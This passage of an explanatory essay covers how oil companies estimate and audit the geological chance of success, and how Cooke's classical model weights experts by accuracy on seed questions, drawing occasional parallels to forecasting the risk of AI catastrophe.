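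Next the team goes back to the weakest condition, because an error there changes Pg the most. Moving a factor from 0.3 to 0.4 raises Pg by a third, while moving one from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it by an eighth. Thimble's weakest factor is the reservoir, so the team pays a contractor to reprocess the seismic data. The sandstone could have looked worse in the new images, but it looks better, and the team raises the reservoir factor to 0.7.

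Four geologists then write down their figures for the reservoir before hearing anyone else's. This protects them from anchoring on the first number spoken. People who had taken Bond's course reported encountering this bias more often than any other. The geologists write 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The one who wrote 0.3 remembers a well 30 kilometres away where minerals had cemented the same sandstone solid. After discussing it, the four revise their figures to 0.65, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.5, and the team uses the average of 0.6. A second AAPG Explorer column claims that averaging independent estimates from four experienced people usually beats giving one geoscientist four more weeks on the problem.

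The estimate now goes to assurance, a review by an independent group before the decision to drill. The reviewers notice that the team marked down both the trap and preservation because the same nearby fault might leak. They leave the doubt under "trap" and raise preservation to 0.95, which in this case increases the prospect's estimated chance of success.

The company records the final estimate of 29% with the date, the five factors, the reasons for each and any disagreement between the team and the reviewers. Bond and colleagues stress the need for a written record because years may pass between the estimate and the drilling.

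Thimble turns out dry, and the team has to identify which condition failed. *Turning dry holes* proposes a decision tree for this, a series of yes-or-no questions that starts with the easiest to answer. Rock fragments from the well show good sandstone, so the reservoir was there. A new map confirms the arch. But the well has no trace of oil or gas, although the same source rock feeds a nearby field. The petroleum never reached Thimble, so the team records a migration failure.

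The team had spent most of its effort on the reservoir. This seems to be common. Rose's *Dealing with risk and uncertainty in exploration* (1987) notes that explorers often don't realise which factor is the main hazard. But one well isn't enough to show that the estimate of 0.7 for migration was too high, because by the team's final figures, migration would fail in about 42% of the cases where the well was dry.

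The pattern across many dry holes is more useful. *Turning dry holes* cites a study by Mathieu of 94 failed targets in the UK North Sea. A missing seal explained 38% of the failures, a missing reservoir 23%, and the lack of a mature source rock only 3%. A company exploring there would have done better to focus on seals and reservoirs than on source rock.

Such figures depend on how the reviewer attributes each failure. The decision tree stops at the first failed condition, so if both the reservoir and the source rock are missing, it counts only the reservoir. This keeps the statistics simple but undercounts failures of the conditions that are hardest to check. A company that used the counts to set its source rock and migration factors would therefore set them too high.

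### Death by 0.9

Because Pg is a product of several factors, small but consistent differences in how geologists score them can change it a lot. Five factors at 0.7 give 17%, and five at 0.8 give 33%. Few geologists could justify choosing 0.8 over 0.7 for a layer of rock they have never seen, yet doing so for all five factors nearly doubles Pg. Anyone who multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps towards an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

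Putting a little doubt on every factor is called "death by 0.9". *Death by 0.9*, GEO ExPro's report on a debate among explorers, quotes a former ExxonMobil geologist who says the phrase was famous in the company's workrooms, especially when the form had nine factors. A geologist who is nearly sure of all nine and gives each one 0.9 ends up with a 39% chance of success when they are multiplied.

Stuart Archer of Harbour Energy complained in the same debate that colleagues refused to give the North Sea's main source rock a probability of 1, although producing fields all around proved that it worked. In a poll that followed, 71 of 103 respondents agreed that a factor can sometimes be 1, though some experienced explorers and lecturers disagreed. The dispute is fairly minor, because a geologist unwilling to write 1 can write 0.99 and barely change the estimate, whereas writing 0.9 to be safe makes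 the estimate too low.

Dividing the problem more finely makes this worse. *A Process for Estimating Geological Risk of Petroleum Exploration Prospects* (Watson, 1998) describes a BHP scheme with about fifty factors. Multiplying fifty factors of 0.98 would give 36%. BHP avoided this by using algorithms that imitated the judgement of experienced explorers to combine the ratings. Watson says the scheme improved BHP's forecasts. The more useful part may have been the detailed peer review it forced on each prospect, which Watson says was valuable in itself.

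### Doubts shared by a whole area

Some conditions are common to every prospect in an area. If a basin's source rock never got hot enough to produce petroleum, all the prospects that depend on it will fail. Geologists call a group of prospects that share the same geology a play. According to *15 Years of Prospect Risk Assessment in BP* (Harper, 2000), BP began separating the risk to the play from the risk to the individual prospect in the 1980s. The prospect's own factor is then its chance of success if the play works.

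A company might drill ten prospects in an undrilled basin where the play has a 40% chance of working and, if it works, each prospect has a 50% chance of success. Each prospect then has a Pg of 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. If the ten were independent, the company would have an 89% chance of at least one discovery. Because they share the play risk, that chance is only about 40%, and the chance of ten dry holes is about 60%.

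The first well also changes the estimates for the other nine prospects. A discovery proves that the play works, which raises each remaining prospect's chance of success to 50%. A dry hole lowers the chance that the play works from 40% to 25%, which reduces each remaining prospect's chance of success to 12.5%.

Splitting the risk makes a new error possible, which Harper calls "double risking". A geologist who doubts the source rock includes that doubt in the play factor of 0.4. Later, when filling in the form for one prospect, the geologist remembers that the source rock is unproven and multiplies by 0.4 again. Pg drops from 20% to 8%, although nobody has learned anything. Thimble's leaking fault was a smaller case of the same error. To prevent it, the team has to write down which doubt each factor covers and whether other prospects share that doubt.

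### Comparing the record with the wells

Proponents accept that a company can define its terms, multiply its factors and review every prospect and still be consistently wrong. It detects such errors by plotting old estimates against results, a comparison the industry calls a lookback.

For chances of success, the simplest method sorts past prospects by their stated Pg and counts the discoveries in each band. An invented company with 60 wells might find this:

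| Stated Pg | Wells | Discoveries expected | Discoveries made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% (average 15%) | 20 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 20–30% (average 25%) | 20 | 5 | 6 | 30% |
| 30–50% (average 40%) | 20 | 8 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 60 | 16 | 15 | 25% |

The company's forecasts are well calibrated in total, but they discriminate poorly between prospects. The bands show that its favourite prospects did hardly better than the ones it rated lowest. This is only weak evidence of poor discrimination, since 20 wells that each had a true 40% chance of success would produce five or fewer discoveries about one time in eight.

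To detect changes over time, the company adds up the stated chances in the order it drills the wells and plots the running total beside the number of discoveries so far. After 40 wells at 25%, it should have about ten discoveries. If it has only four, which would happen by luck less than 2% of the time, something has probably gone wrong, and the point where the two lines separate suggests when. Citron (2020), in *Performance Tracking*, recommends such a plot for spotting when a drilling programme "falls outside of statistical control".

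Estimates of size need a different plot, because the geologist gives a range instead of a single probability. Oil companies write P80 for the volume they think a discovery has an 80% chance of exceeding. If the ranges are right, a fifth of discoveries will be smaller than their P80, another fifth will fall between P80 and P60, and so on. A percentile histogram shows the share of discoveries that fell in each of these five ranges, from smallest to largest. A tall bar on the left means the company often finds less than it estimated.

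Bond and colleagues charted 14 such studies together, covering the mid-1980s to 2015, and the left-hand bar is generally far too tall. The plot also helps identify the cause of the error. Rose says the usual cause is a low estimate that isn't low enough, which pulls up the average, rather than an exaggerated high estimate.

Lookbacks sometimes reveal technical errors rather than psychological ones. One company drilled 48 wells in a year and found much more petroleum than it had forecast. Reviewers traced the whole difference to two wells that shared a mistake in converting seismic echo times into depths. The company corrected the method everywhere, and the next year's total was back within the range managers considered acceptable.

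Lookbacks are least useful for checking very small probabilities. AAPG Explorer's *Phrases Can Raise Decision Results* says explorers almost automatically give high-risk prospects a 10% to 15% chance of success, when most deserve 1% to 5%. A company could test this by drilling 100 of them and seeing whether it made about 12 discoveries or about three, but such wells are rarely profitable.

### New information should leave the average alone

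Thimble's seismic study could have raised the reservoir factor to 0.7 or lowered it to 0.3. If the team thought the two results equally likely, Pg had an even chance of becoming 28% or 12%, and the average of those is the 20% it started with. Peel and Brooks (2015), in *What to expect when you are prospecting*, show that this has to be true of any new information:

Pg now = (chance of good news × Pg after good news) + (chance of bad news × Pg after bad news)

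In their example, a prospect starts with a Pg of 35%, and a survey will either raise it to 50% or lower it to 10%. The good result must have a probability of 62.5%, because 0.625 × 50 + 0.375 × 10 = 35. A team that thought the good result was more likely than that should already have put Pg above 35%.

Peel and Brooks, who held senior posts in oil companies and the British government's licensing office, say many people in the industry expect more work on a prospect to raise its Pg. In their example, a manager tells a geologist to spend a year on a prospect and raise its Pg from 0.2 to at least 0.3. An honest geologist can meet that target only by luck. They compare the work to an ultrasound scan, which tells parents more about the sex of a baby but doesn't make a girl more likely.

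The average Pg stays the same, but Pg can fall for most prospects. A perfect survey of that 35% prospect would lower Pg to zero 65% of the time and raise it to 100% the other 35%. A less informative survey, one that can rule a trap out but never fully confirm it, will usually raise Pg slightly and occasionally lower it a lot.

Research is still worthwhile because it changes which prospects the company drills. Peel and Brooks imagine ten prospects, each with a Pg of 25%. After further study, about four still look worth drilling, with an average Pg of around 50%. Expected discoveries fall from 2.5 to 2.2, but the company avoids paying for six wells that would probably have been dry.

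The rule also helps managers catch inflated estimates. If 100 prospects are accurately estimated at 20% to start with, about 20 will succeed. Half of those that ever reach 50% should succeed, so at most about 40 of the 100 should reach it. If a team raises 70 of them to 50%, its estimates are probably wrong, unless the prospects share a play risk and good news about it raised all their estimates. Peel and Brooks say that improvement year after year across many prospects may be a sign of "nongeological influences".

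The same arithmetic applies to anyone who expects research to lower their estimate of AI risk. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and expects that a better understanding of AI will bring it down to 4% on average, should say 4% now. They can keep their estimate at 10% and still believe it will probably fall, but only if they also accept that it might rise by enough to balance the likely fall. For example, an 80% chance of dropping to 4% and a 20% chance of rising to 34% average out at 10%.

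An estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 should already allow for the safety research that people are likely to do by then, so only unexpectedly good progress should lower it. This weakens the objection that safety research can make AI safer, whereas a seismic survey doesn't change the rock. Showing how much the research helps requires two estimates, one with the research and one without, as in the 2026 Delphi study's two scenarios.

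For very small probabilities, a rise is much more informative than a fall. If someone's estimate of AI extinction starts at 1% and they update it correctly, it has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%. They should normally expect a slow decline from 1% to 0.5% as years pass without a catastrophe. But when many forecasters raise their estimates together, they have usually read the same news, so their increases count as a single surprise.

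### The risk police

Reviewers can correct a team's estimates only if the team can't overrule or avoid them. Bond and colleagues want a permanent assurance group that reports to the head of exploration. A group inside a regional office would depend on managers who want their own wells approved, and one that meets only when needed gets distracted by other work. They suggest several reviews as a prospect develops, with written comments ideally within a week. Some business units have let prospects skip the process, and Bond and colleagues want senior managers to refuse to consider any that do.

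In most companies the technical team sets the final figure, even if the reviewers disagree, and the company tells the decision-maker about any dispute. A few companies let the reviewers set the figure. The usual arrangement keeps responsibility with the people who know the prospect best, but a determined team can get its way if the decision-maker also wants to drill.

Geologists have called these reviewers the "risk police". In *The Risk Police*, Glenn McMaster, who had done the job for 17 years, lists complaints that reviewers stifled creativity, made geologists averse to risk, cut exploratory drilling, led to job losses and nearly ended exploration in truly new areas. He believes that when managers use them properly, reviewers add value by challenging assumptions and openly discussing each prospect's weaknesses.

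Bond and colleagues answer the critics in much the same way, saying that such problems tend to come from badly designed or badly run assurance, not from the idea itself. This makes the idea hard to refute, since a supporter can blame any failure on how a company carried it out. They also say that the only real alternative is no oversight before investing. That claim is too strong, because a company could give more weight to geologists with good records or compare each estimate with the success rate of similar wells.

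The complaint about caution is harder to dismiss because lookbacks can't test it. If reviewers are too optimistic, the company finds out by drilling, but if they are too pessimistic, it doesn't drill, and the missed discovery never enters the record unless a competitor makes it. Reviewers who care about their reputations therefore have a reason to be strict. Bond and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when they advise involving reviewers early, because reviewers who know a prospect well are less likely to be too conservative about it.

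### Paying for accuracy

A company whose geologists gain from getting wells drilled can try paying them for being right, as Amoco did in the 1990s. *Fourteen Years of Risk Assessment at Amoco and BP* (McMaster and Carragher, 2003) compares Amoco with BP, which didn't link pay to the results of risk assessment. Amoco imposed standard software, numerical estimates and a central Prospect Quality Team. BP relied more on peer review and rated risks with a traffic-light system. McMaster and Carragher, who both worked for the merged company, think both approaches succeeded and that no single approach is right.

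Amoco's discoveries fell below the P80 of its annual forecast for three years in a row. If the forecasts had been sound, that would have happened less than 1% of the time. The company then offered its technical staff a reward if the year's total fell between the P70 and the P30 of the forecast. For the next three years, the totals were within the limits managers had set, although better seismic data or stricter reviewers could also explain this.

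Judging a whole year's wells together avoids the problem McVay saw in judging people on single projects, because no geologist can win the reward by being pessimistic about one prospect. But the staff can win it more often by making the forecast too wide. With an honest forecast, the result has a 40% chance of landing between P70 and P30. If the staff centre the forecast correctly but make it twice as wide as it should be, the chance rises to about 71%, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve. A scoring rule that also penalises unnecessary width would remove this incentive. Amoco's staff had been too confident, so some extra width may have improved their forecasts.

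### Results that never reach the geologists

The argument depends on people learning from results, which is where practice falls furthest short. Citron reports a 2015 survey of 48 companies' assurance teams, in which 37 said they regularly reviewed wells after drilling. About half of those 37 gave the combined results to management every year. Only 40% of the 37, or about 15 of the 48 companies, shared them with the exploration staff. At most of the other companies, the people who make the estimates were apparently not learning how accurate they had been.

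A 2019 survey of 36 companies and government agencies found that the problem persisted. Bond and colleagues call this the survey's most revealing result, and they quote a warning from a study of organisational learning that "a lesson is not learned until something changes." Both surveys went to members of a network for assurance specialists, so the wider industry probably does worse.

Sodir's *Quality Assurance of Subsurface Evaluations* describes a network that aims to help companies exchange assurance methods and lookbacks. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate (Sodir), the country's petroleum regulator, hosts the network, and its members in January 2026 included Equinor, Shell and Aker BP. Pooling results would help most with rare outcomes, because no single company drills enough wells to learn much about them.

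### What other fields could copy

Rose wrote his guest post because he wanted other scientists to adopt these methods. His immediate target was climate research, which he thought biased, and he had little respect for academic peer review. His proposals don't depend on that quarrel. Together with the advice of Bond, Citron and the AAPG columns, they come to this:

- Write down what counts as success before estimating it.
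- Estimate each necessary condition separately, and spend the most time on the weakest.
- Develop several competing explanations of the evidence, including ones in which the favoured idea fails.
- Have people write their estimates independently before they discuss them.
- Give the result to reviewers who gain nothing from a high or low number.
- Keep a dated record, compare it with what happened, and tell the people who made the estimates.

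Bond adds the "pre-mortem", in which a team considers in advance what could go wrong and why. A group estimating the risk of AI catastrophe could adopt nearly all of these practices now, but it would have difficulty finding reviewers who know enough about AI to challenge an estimate and have nothing at stake in the answer.

Rose thought other sciences could routinely use all his techniques except perhaps the "post-audit", comparing predictions with results, because nobody seemed to test those of academic scientists. He also credited post-audits with gradually driving "incompetents and feather-merchants" out of petroleum geology.

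## The performance-weighting view: count experts by their measured accuracy

The team assessing Thimble gave four geologists an equal say on the reservoir. The one who doubted the sandstone raised their own estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 after hearing the others, and nobody asked which of the four had usually been right about reservoirs. Roger Cooke, a mathematician retired from Delft University of Technology, would have asked that first. In his method, an analyst tests the experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well.

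Cooke and two colleagues proposed the method in 1988. He calls it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since used it for nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat, where it supported decisions during a long eruption that began in 1995. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method for both evaluating experts and pooling their estimates, and describe it as "fairly demanding".

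### Ten questions with known answers

A seed question has to come from the experts' own field, and the experts must not know the answer. A petroleum geologist might have to estimate the thickness of a sandstone in a well whose results the owner hasn't published. The geologist gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the values that the true thickness has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Someone who answers 20, 50 and 110 metres is 90% sure that the sandstone is between 20 and 110 metres thick.

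The three numbers mark out four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The calibration score measures how far an expert's results are from those shares. The analyst first computes

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where N is the number of seeds, each s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and each p is the share that should have. An empty interval adds nothing. T is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the p-value of T, meaning the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The model takes that probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation when there are ten seeds.

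Suppose three geologists, Ruth, Omar and Piet, each answer ten seeds.

| Expert | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Omar | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| Piet | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Ruth's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten seed questions, because exactly matching the expected proportions would require half a true value in each outer interval. Omar's 90% ranges contained six of the ten true values, and Piet's contained only two.

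An expert could do well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at both ends. The score compares the expert's answer with simply spreading the probability evenly over that whole range:

I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

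Here each r is the share of the range that lies in an interval. If the range runs from 0 to 100 metres, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seeds.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, except that experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. To choose the cut-off, the analyst scores the pooled forecast on the seeds as if it came from one more expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the best score.

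If Ruth and Omar have information scores of 0.55 and Piet has 1.76, their products are 0.46, 0.056 and 0.000009. Without a cut-off, Ruth gets 89% of the weight, Omar 11% and Piet about 0.002%. With any cut-off between Omar's score and Ruth's, Ruth gets all of it.

### One expert takes nearly everything

Piet's ranges were a quarter as wide as Omar's, which tripled his information score. But missing four more seeds than Omar made his calibration score about 20,000 times lower. Calibration scores vary so much more than information scores that they almost entirely determine each expert's weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) looked at 33 studies and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In 12 of the 33, the most widely used version of the model reproduced one expert's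 answers.

Most experts do badly on these tests. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% had a calibration score below 0.05. The weights only compare the experts with one another, so someone comes first even on a very poor panel. In a study of political violence, all 15 experts scored below 0.001, and the model still gave one of them 98% of the weight.

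Ten seeds are also a short test. Omar's results are what we would expect from a person whose 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time. In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) calculated that with ten seeds, such a person has a 14% chance of getting a higher calibration score than a perfectly calibrated expert, and with five seeds, a 24% chance. Ruth has eight times Omar's weight because two true values fell inside her ranges and outside his.

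The weights can therefore change completely when the analyst changes a few seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, describe a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. They recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of leaving out three seed questions. Eight experts got some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%.

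### Do the weights work on new questions?

In the first comparisons, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the evaluators used the model's own formula and the same seed questions that had set the weights. The comparisons therefore favored performance weighting, because they didn't test it on new questions.

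The questions that experts are asked to forecast are rarely resolved in time to check their answers, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the seed questions and score the pooled forecast on the rest. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani did this most thoroughly, in a 2014 paper covering 62 studies. They tried every possible split of the seed questions, which comes to 1,022 splits for a study with ten. According to Cooke, performance weights beat equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies, and their score was typically more than twice as high.

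Colson and Cooke then ran the same code on 33 newer studies, with panels of four to 21 experts and seven to 17 seeds. They preferred to set the weights on 80% of the seeds, because weights based on only a few were very unstable. Performance weights were ahead in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. But the typical ratio between the scores was only 1.44, compared with 3.36 on the seeds used to set the weights, so most of the apparent advantage came from testing the weights on the same questions that had set them. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies, and performance weights were ahead in 42.

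The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the hidden seeds in those 49 studies, the pooled forecast had an average calibration score of 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Colson and Cooke call a difference of this size quite small, which is fair given that scores on a single panel differ by factors of thousands. An engineer who needs a usable range for a pipe's corrosion rate would probably accept the lower calibration score to get a range half as wide. The trade-off is worse for anyone interested in extreme outcomes, because narrowing a range makes outcomes outside it look less likely.

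All these results use the model's own score, and Cooke helped write most of the papers, although he also published the data so that others could check the results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi offer a test that doesn't depend on the score. They measured how close the pooled median came to the truth in 570 predictions. Compared with the usual shortcut of averaging the experts' medians, pooling their whole distributions reduced the typical error by a factor of 1.46 with equal weights and 1.65 with performance weights. The performance weights themselves therefore account for a factor of only about 1.13. Most of the benefit came from asking for ranges and pooling them properly, which doesn't require seed questions.

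In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up. The pooled distributions had medians close to 200 with either set of weights.

### Clemen's objections

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen was the first to press the question of whether the weights hold up on questions other than the seed questions used to set them. He also asked whether the scoring gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly.

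Experts can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly, because the calibration score depends on the whole set of answers. Suppose an expert is certain that all ten true values will land inside her 90% ranges, five above her medians and five below. Her score would be 0.55. If she deliberately moves one range so far up that the true value falls below it, her score rises to 0.68, because a calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about one true value in ten. Few experts know enough to do this, and honest answers are the best strategy over a large number of seeds, but most studies have about ten.

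In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied that scoring questions one at a time gives worse results. He imagined two weather forecasters who each give a 5% chance of rain on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains on five of the 5% days, 15 of the 15% days, and so on. For the "sharp" forecaster, it never rains on days below 50% and always rains on days above. The sharp forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17 (lower is better). Cooke thinks this is absurd, since the sharp forecaster's percentages are wildly inaccurate.

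Many people would still prefer the sharp forecaster, who knew exactly which days would be wet. Whether calibration or discrimination matters more in Cooke's example depends on the purpose. A company choosing between prospects needs discrimination, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing one catastrophe needs the probability itself to be right.

To test the weights on new data, Clemen removed one seed at a time, set the weights using the rest and used them to predict the missing one. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which would happen by luck about one time in five. Cooke answered with 13 studies that had at least 16 seeds. He split each study's seeds in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by luck at 0.12%, but that calculation treats the two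 halves of a study as independent even though the same experts answered both.

Cooke's better argument is that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they deserve equal weight and the pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads looks four times as good, and the pooled chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then grades that forecast on the tail that was removed. Whichever toss is removed, the pooled forecast shifts away from its result.

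This is a flaw in Clemen's test, but the example also shows how fragile such weights are. On fresh tosses of a fair coin, weights learned from nine tosses would still do slightly worse than equal weights, because nine tosses can't split evenly between heads and tails. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used Clemen's approach on larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in a set of 28 studies but not in a set of 40. Colson and Cooke distrust both results because the numbers don't match those from the standard software.

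Performance weights probably beat equal weights by a modest margin on the measure they were designed for, though not on every panel. In a San Diego study in Colson and Cooke's collection, they did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions the researchers used to set them.

### Skilled experts and noisy weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested whether the differences between experts are mostly luck, as a supporter of equal weights could argue. They made 1,000 scrambled panels per study by randomly reassigning the experts' answers to each seed among imaginary experts. If skill didn't matter, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies.

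This is good evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others do. It doesn't refute the idea that equal weights are at least as good, although the researchers argue that it does. A company might know that its geologists differ in skill and still do better by averaging their estimates, if a ten-question test often picks the wrong person or if the geologists' errors partly cancel out.

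Calleo tested the weights in a simulation with eight experts and 20 seeds, and graded the results with a standard rule for quantiles instead of the model's own score. With the usual cut-off, one or two experts received nearly all the weight, and the errors on new questions ranged from 6% lower than with equal weights to 1% higher. Without a cut-off, the errors were 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. If real panels behave like the simulated ones, weighting experts by their accuracy is sound, but discarding most of the panel is a mistake. Some practitioners already set the cut-off low enough to keep everyone. Cooke wrote in 2008 that this had worked well, even though it doesn't fit the theory.

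Calleo mainly examines a different weakness, the chi-squared formula's assumption that the seeds are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, and if an unexpected event shifts all the answers together, a well-calibrated expert will miss many seeds at once. In the most extreme of Calleo's simulations, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

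One of the real studies concerned oil markets and economic growth. Its 20 seed questions included GDP growth and OPEC's share of world oil demand, each over three periods. Calleo estimates that they were worth about 11 independent questions, but possibly as few as 8 or as many as 14. The original analysis gave all the weight to one of six experts, whose calibration score was 0.011. After the correction, that expert's score rose to 0.107, and a second expert received 16.5% of the weight.

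*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) applied five measures of calibration, including the chi-squared test, to 6,864 estimates from 49 studies. The measures behaved differently, so an expert's weight depends partly on which one the analyst chooses. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes equal weighting as difficult to beat in inflation surveys, where forecasters come and go from one quarter to the next. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026), weights based on both past accuracy and current forecasts did beat equal weighting on a long-running survey of professional forecasters. Performance weighting seems to work best where there is a long record to learn from, which a panel on AI catastrophe would lack.

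### Discussion instead of weights

Equal weighting needs no seed questions and avoids having to tell a distinguished scientist that their opinion carries 0.002% of the weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weighting did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. The weakness of equal weighting is that it gives Piet a third of the total weight.

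The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is meant to improve experts' answers before they are averaged. Each expert first answers alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how sure they are that the truth lies in the range. The experts then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences, and answer again in private. The facilitator averages the second set of answers, normally with equal weights. Thimble's team did almost the same thing when it assessed the reservoir.

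IDEA can also be used with seed questions. In a reliability assessment for Australia's Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. Discussion and equal weighting improved calibration, and performance weights then made the ranges narrower. Researchers have also used IDEA to quantify individual steps in models of AI risk.

In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their own judgements and then discuss them with a facilitator. They then agree on a single distribution, the one a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. They don't have to give up their own views to do this.

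SHELF suits a question on which one person has crucial information. If the geologist who remembers the cemented sandstone is right, the others should move their estimates a long way towards 0.3, and they could not have learned that from a test of past accuracy. But SHELF's result depends heavily on the facilitator and on who argues well. Specialists and superforecasters argued about extinction from AI for four months in the 2022 tournament and barely changed their estimates, so a SHELF group on the same question might struggle to agree on what an impartial observer would believe.

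### Averaging very small numbers

Analysts must also choose a formula for combining the answers, and the choice matters much more for small probabilities than for ordinary ones. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%.

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 1 in 90 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | 1 in 600 |
| Median | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
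| Geometric mean of odds, with the log-odds then multiplied by 1.5 | 0.006% | 1 in 16,000 |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. For nine geologists at 20% and one at 40%, the geometric mean of odds gives 21.6% and the arithmetic mean gives 22%, so the choice between them would make little difference to an oil company.

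The mean makes sense if one of the ten experts understands the problem and we have no idea which. The right figure then has a one in ten chance of being 10%, which alone contributes a percentage point to the estimate. The geometric mean makes more sense if all ten are making noisy estimates of the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The mean is the better choice for anyone who thinks the AI debate is between people with the right theory and people with the wrong one.

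The mean also gives too much influence to the expert with the highest estimate, and the geometric mean to the expert with the lowest. If nine experts say 1% and one says one in a billion, the geometric mean falls to 0.2%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

When experts give ranges, Colson and Cooke favour averaging their probability distributions rather than the end points of their ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Averaging end points produced a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of their 33 studies. This is a strong reason not to average quantiles, but it is little help in deciding how to combine probabilities of 0.1% and 10%.

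The Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015, gave more weight to people with good past scores. Colson and Cooke note that choosing superforecasters amounts to giving 98% of the participants no weight. The project also pushed the pooled forecast away from 50%, a step forecasters call extremizing.

Extremizing compensates for information that people hold separately. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each sees a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces would say about 84%. Multiplying the log-odds of the average by a number above 1 moves it in the right direction.

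Extremizing a forecast, or moving it away from 50%, can shift it in the wrong direction when the event is rare. Suppose two forecasters both start at 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would say about 9%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would instead cut the 1% back to 0.1%, where the forecasters started. The analyst has to know the forecasters' starting points and how much of their evidence they share to extremize correctly. People who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe don't agree on a starting point, and they have mostly read the same arguments, so there is little case for extremizing their answers.

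The choice of weights can matter even more than the pooling rule. If the expert who said 10% had done best on the seed questions and received 90% of the weight, the mean would be 9%. If that expert had done badly, the mean would be 0.1%.

### Weighting experts on AI catastrophe

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of AI catastrophe that uses the classical model. The AI Impacts surveys give every respondent equal weight, and the 2026 Delphi study averaged its experts' answers without testing their accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi advise against sending questionnaires to many experts and hoping enough of them reply, which is how AI Impacts gathers its answers.

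One difficulty is that the model works with quantities, while a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. An analyst could instead ask how many people AI will kill by 2100. But an expert who thinks extinction has a 4% chance and one who thinks it has a 0.01% chance could give the same three quantiles, since extinction would lie above both experts' 95% quantiles. The model would then spread the top 5% of the probability evenly between that quantile and the end of the range, so the pooled chance of extinction would depend on where the analyst had set the end.

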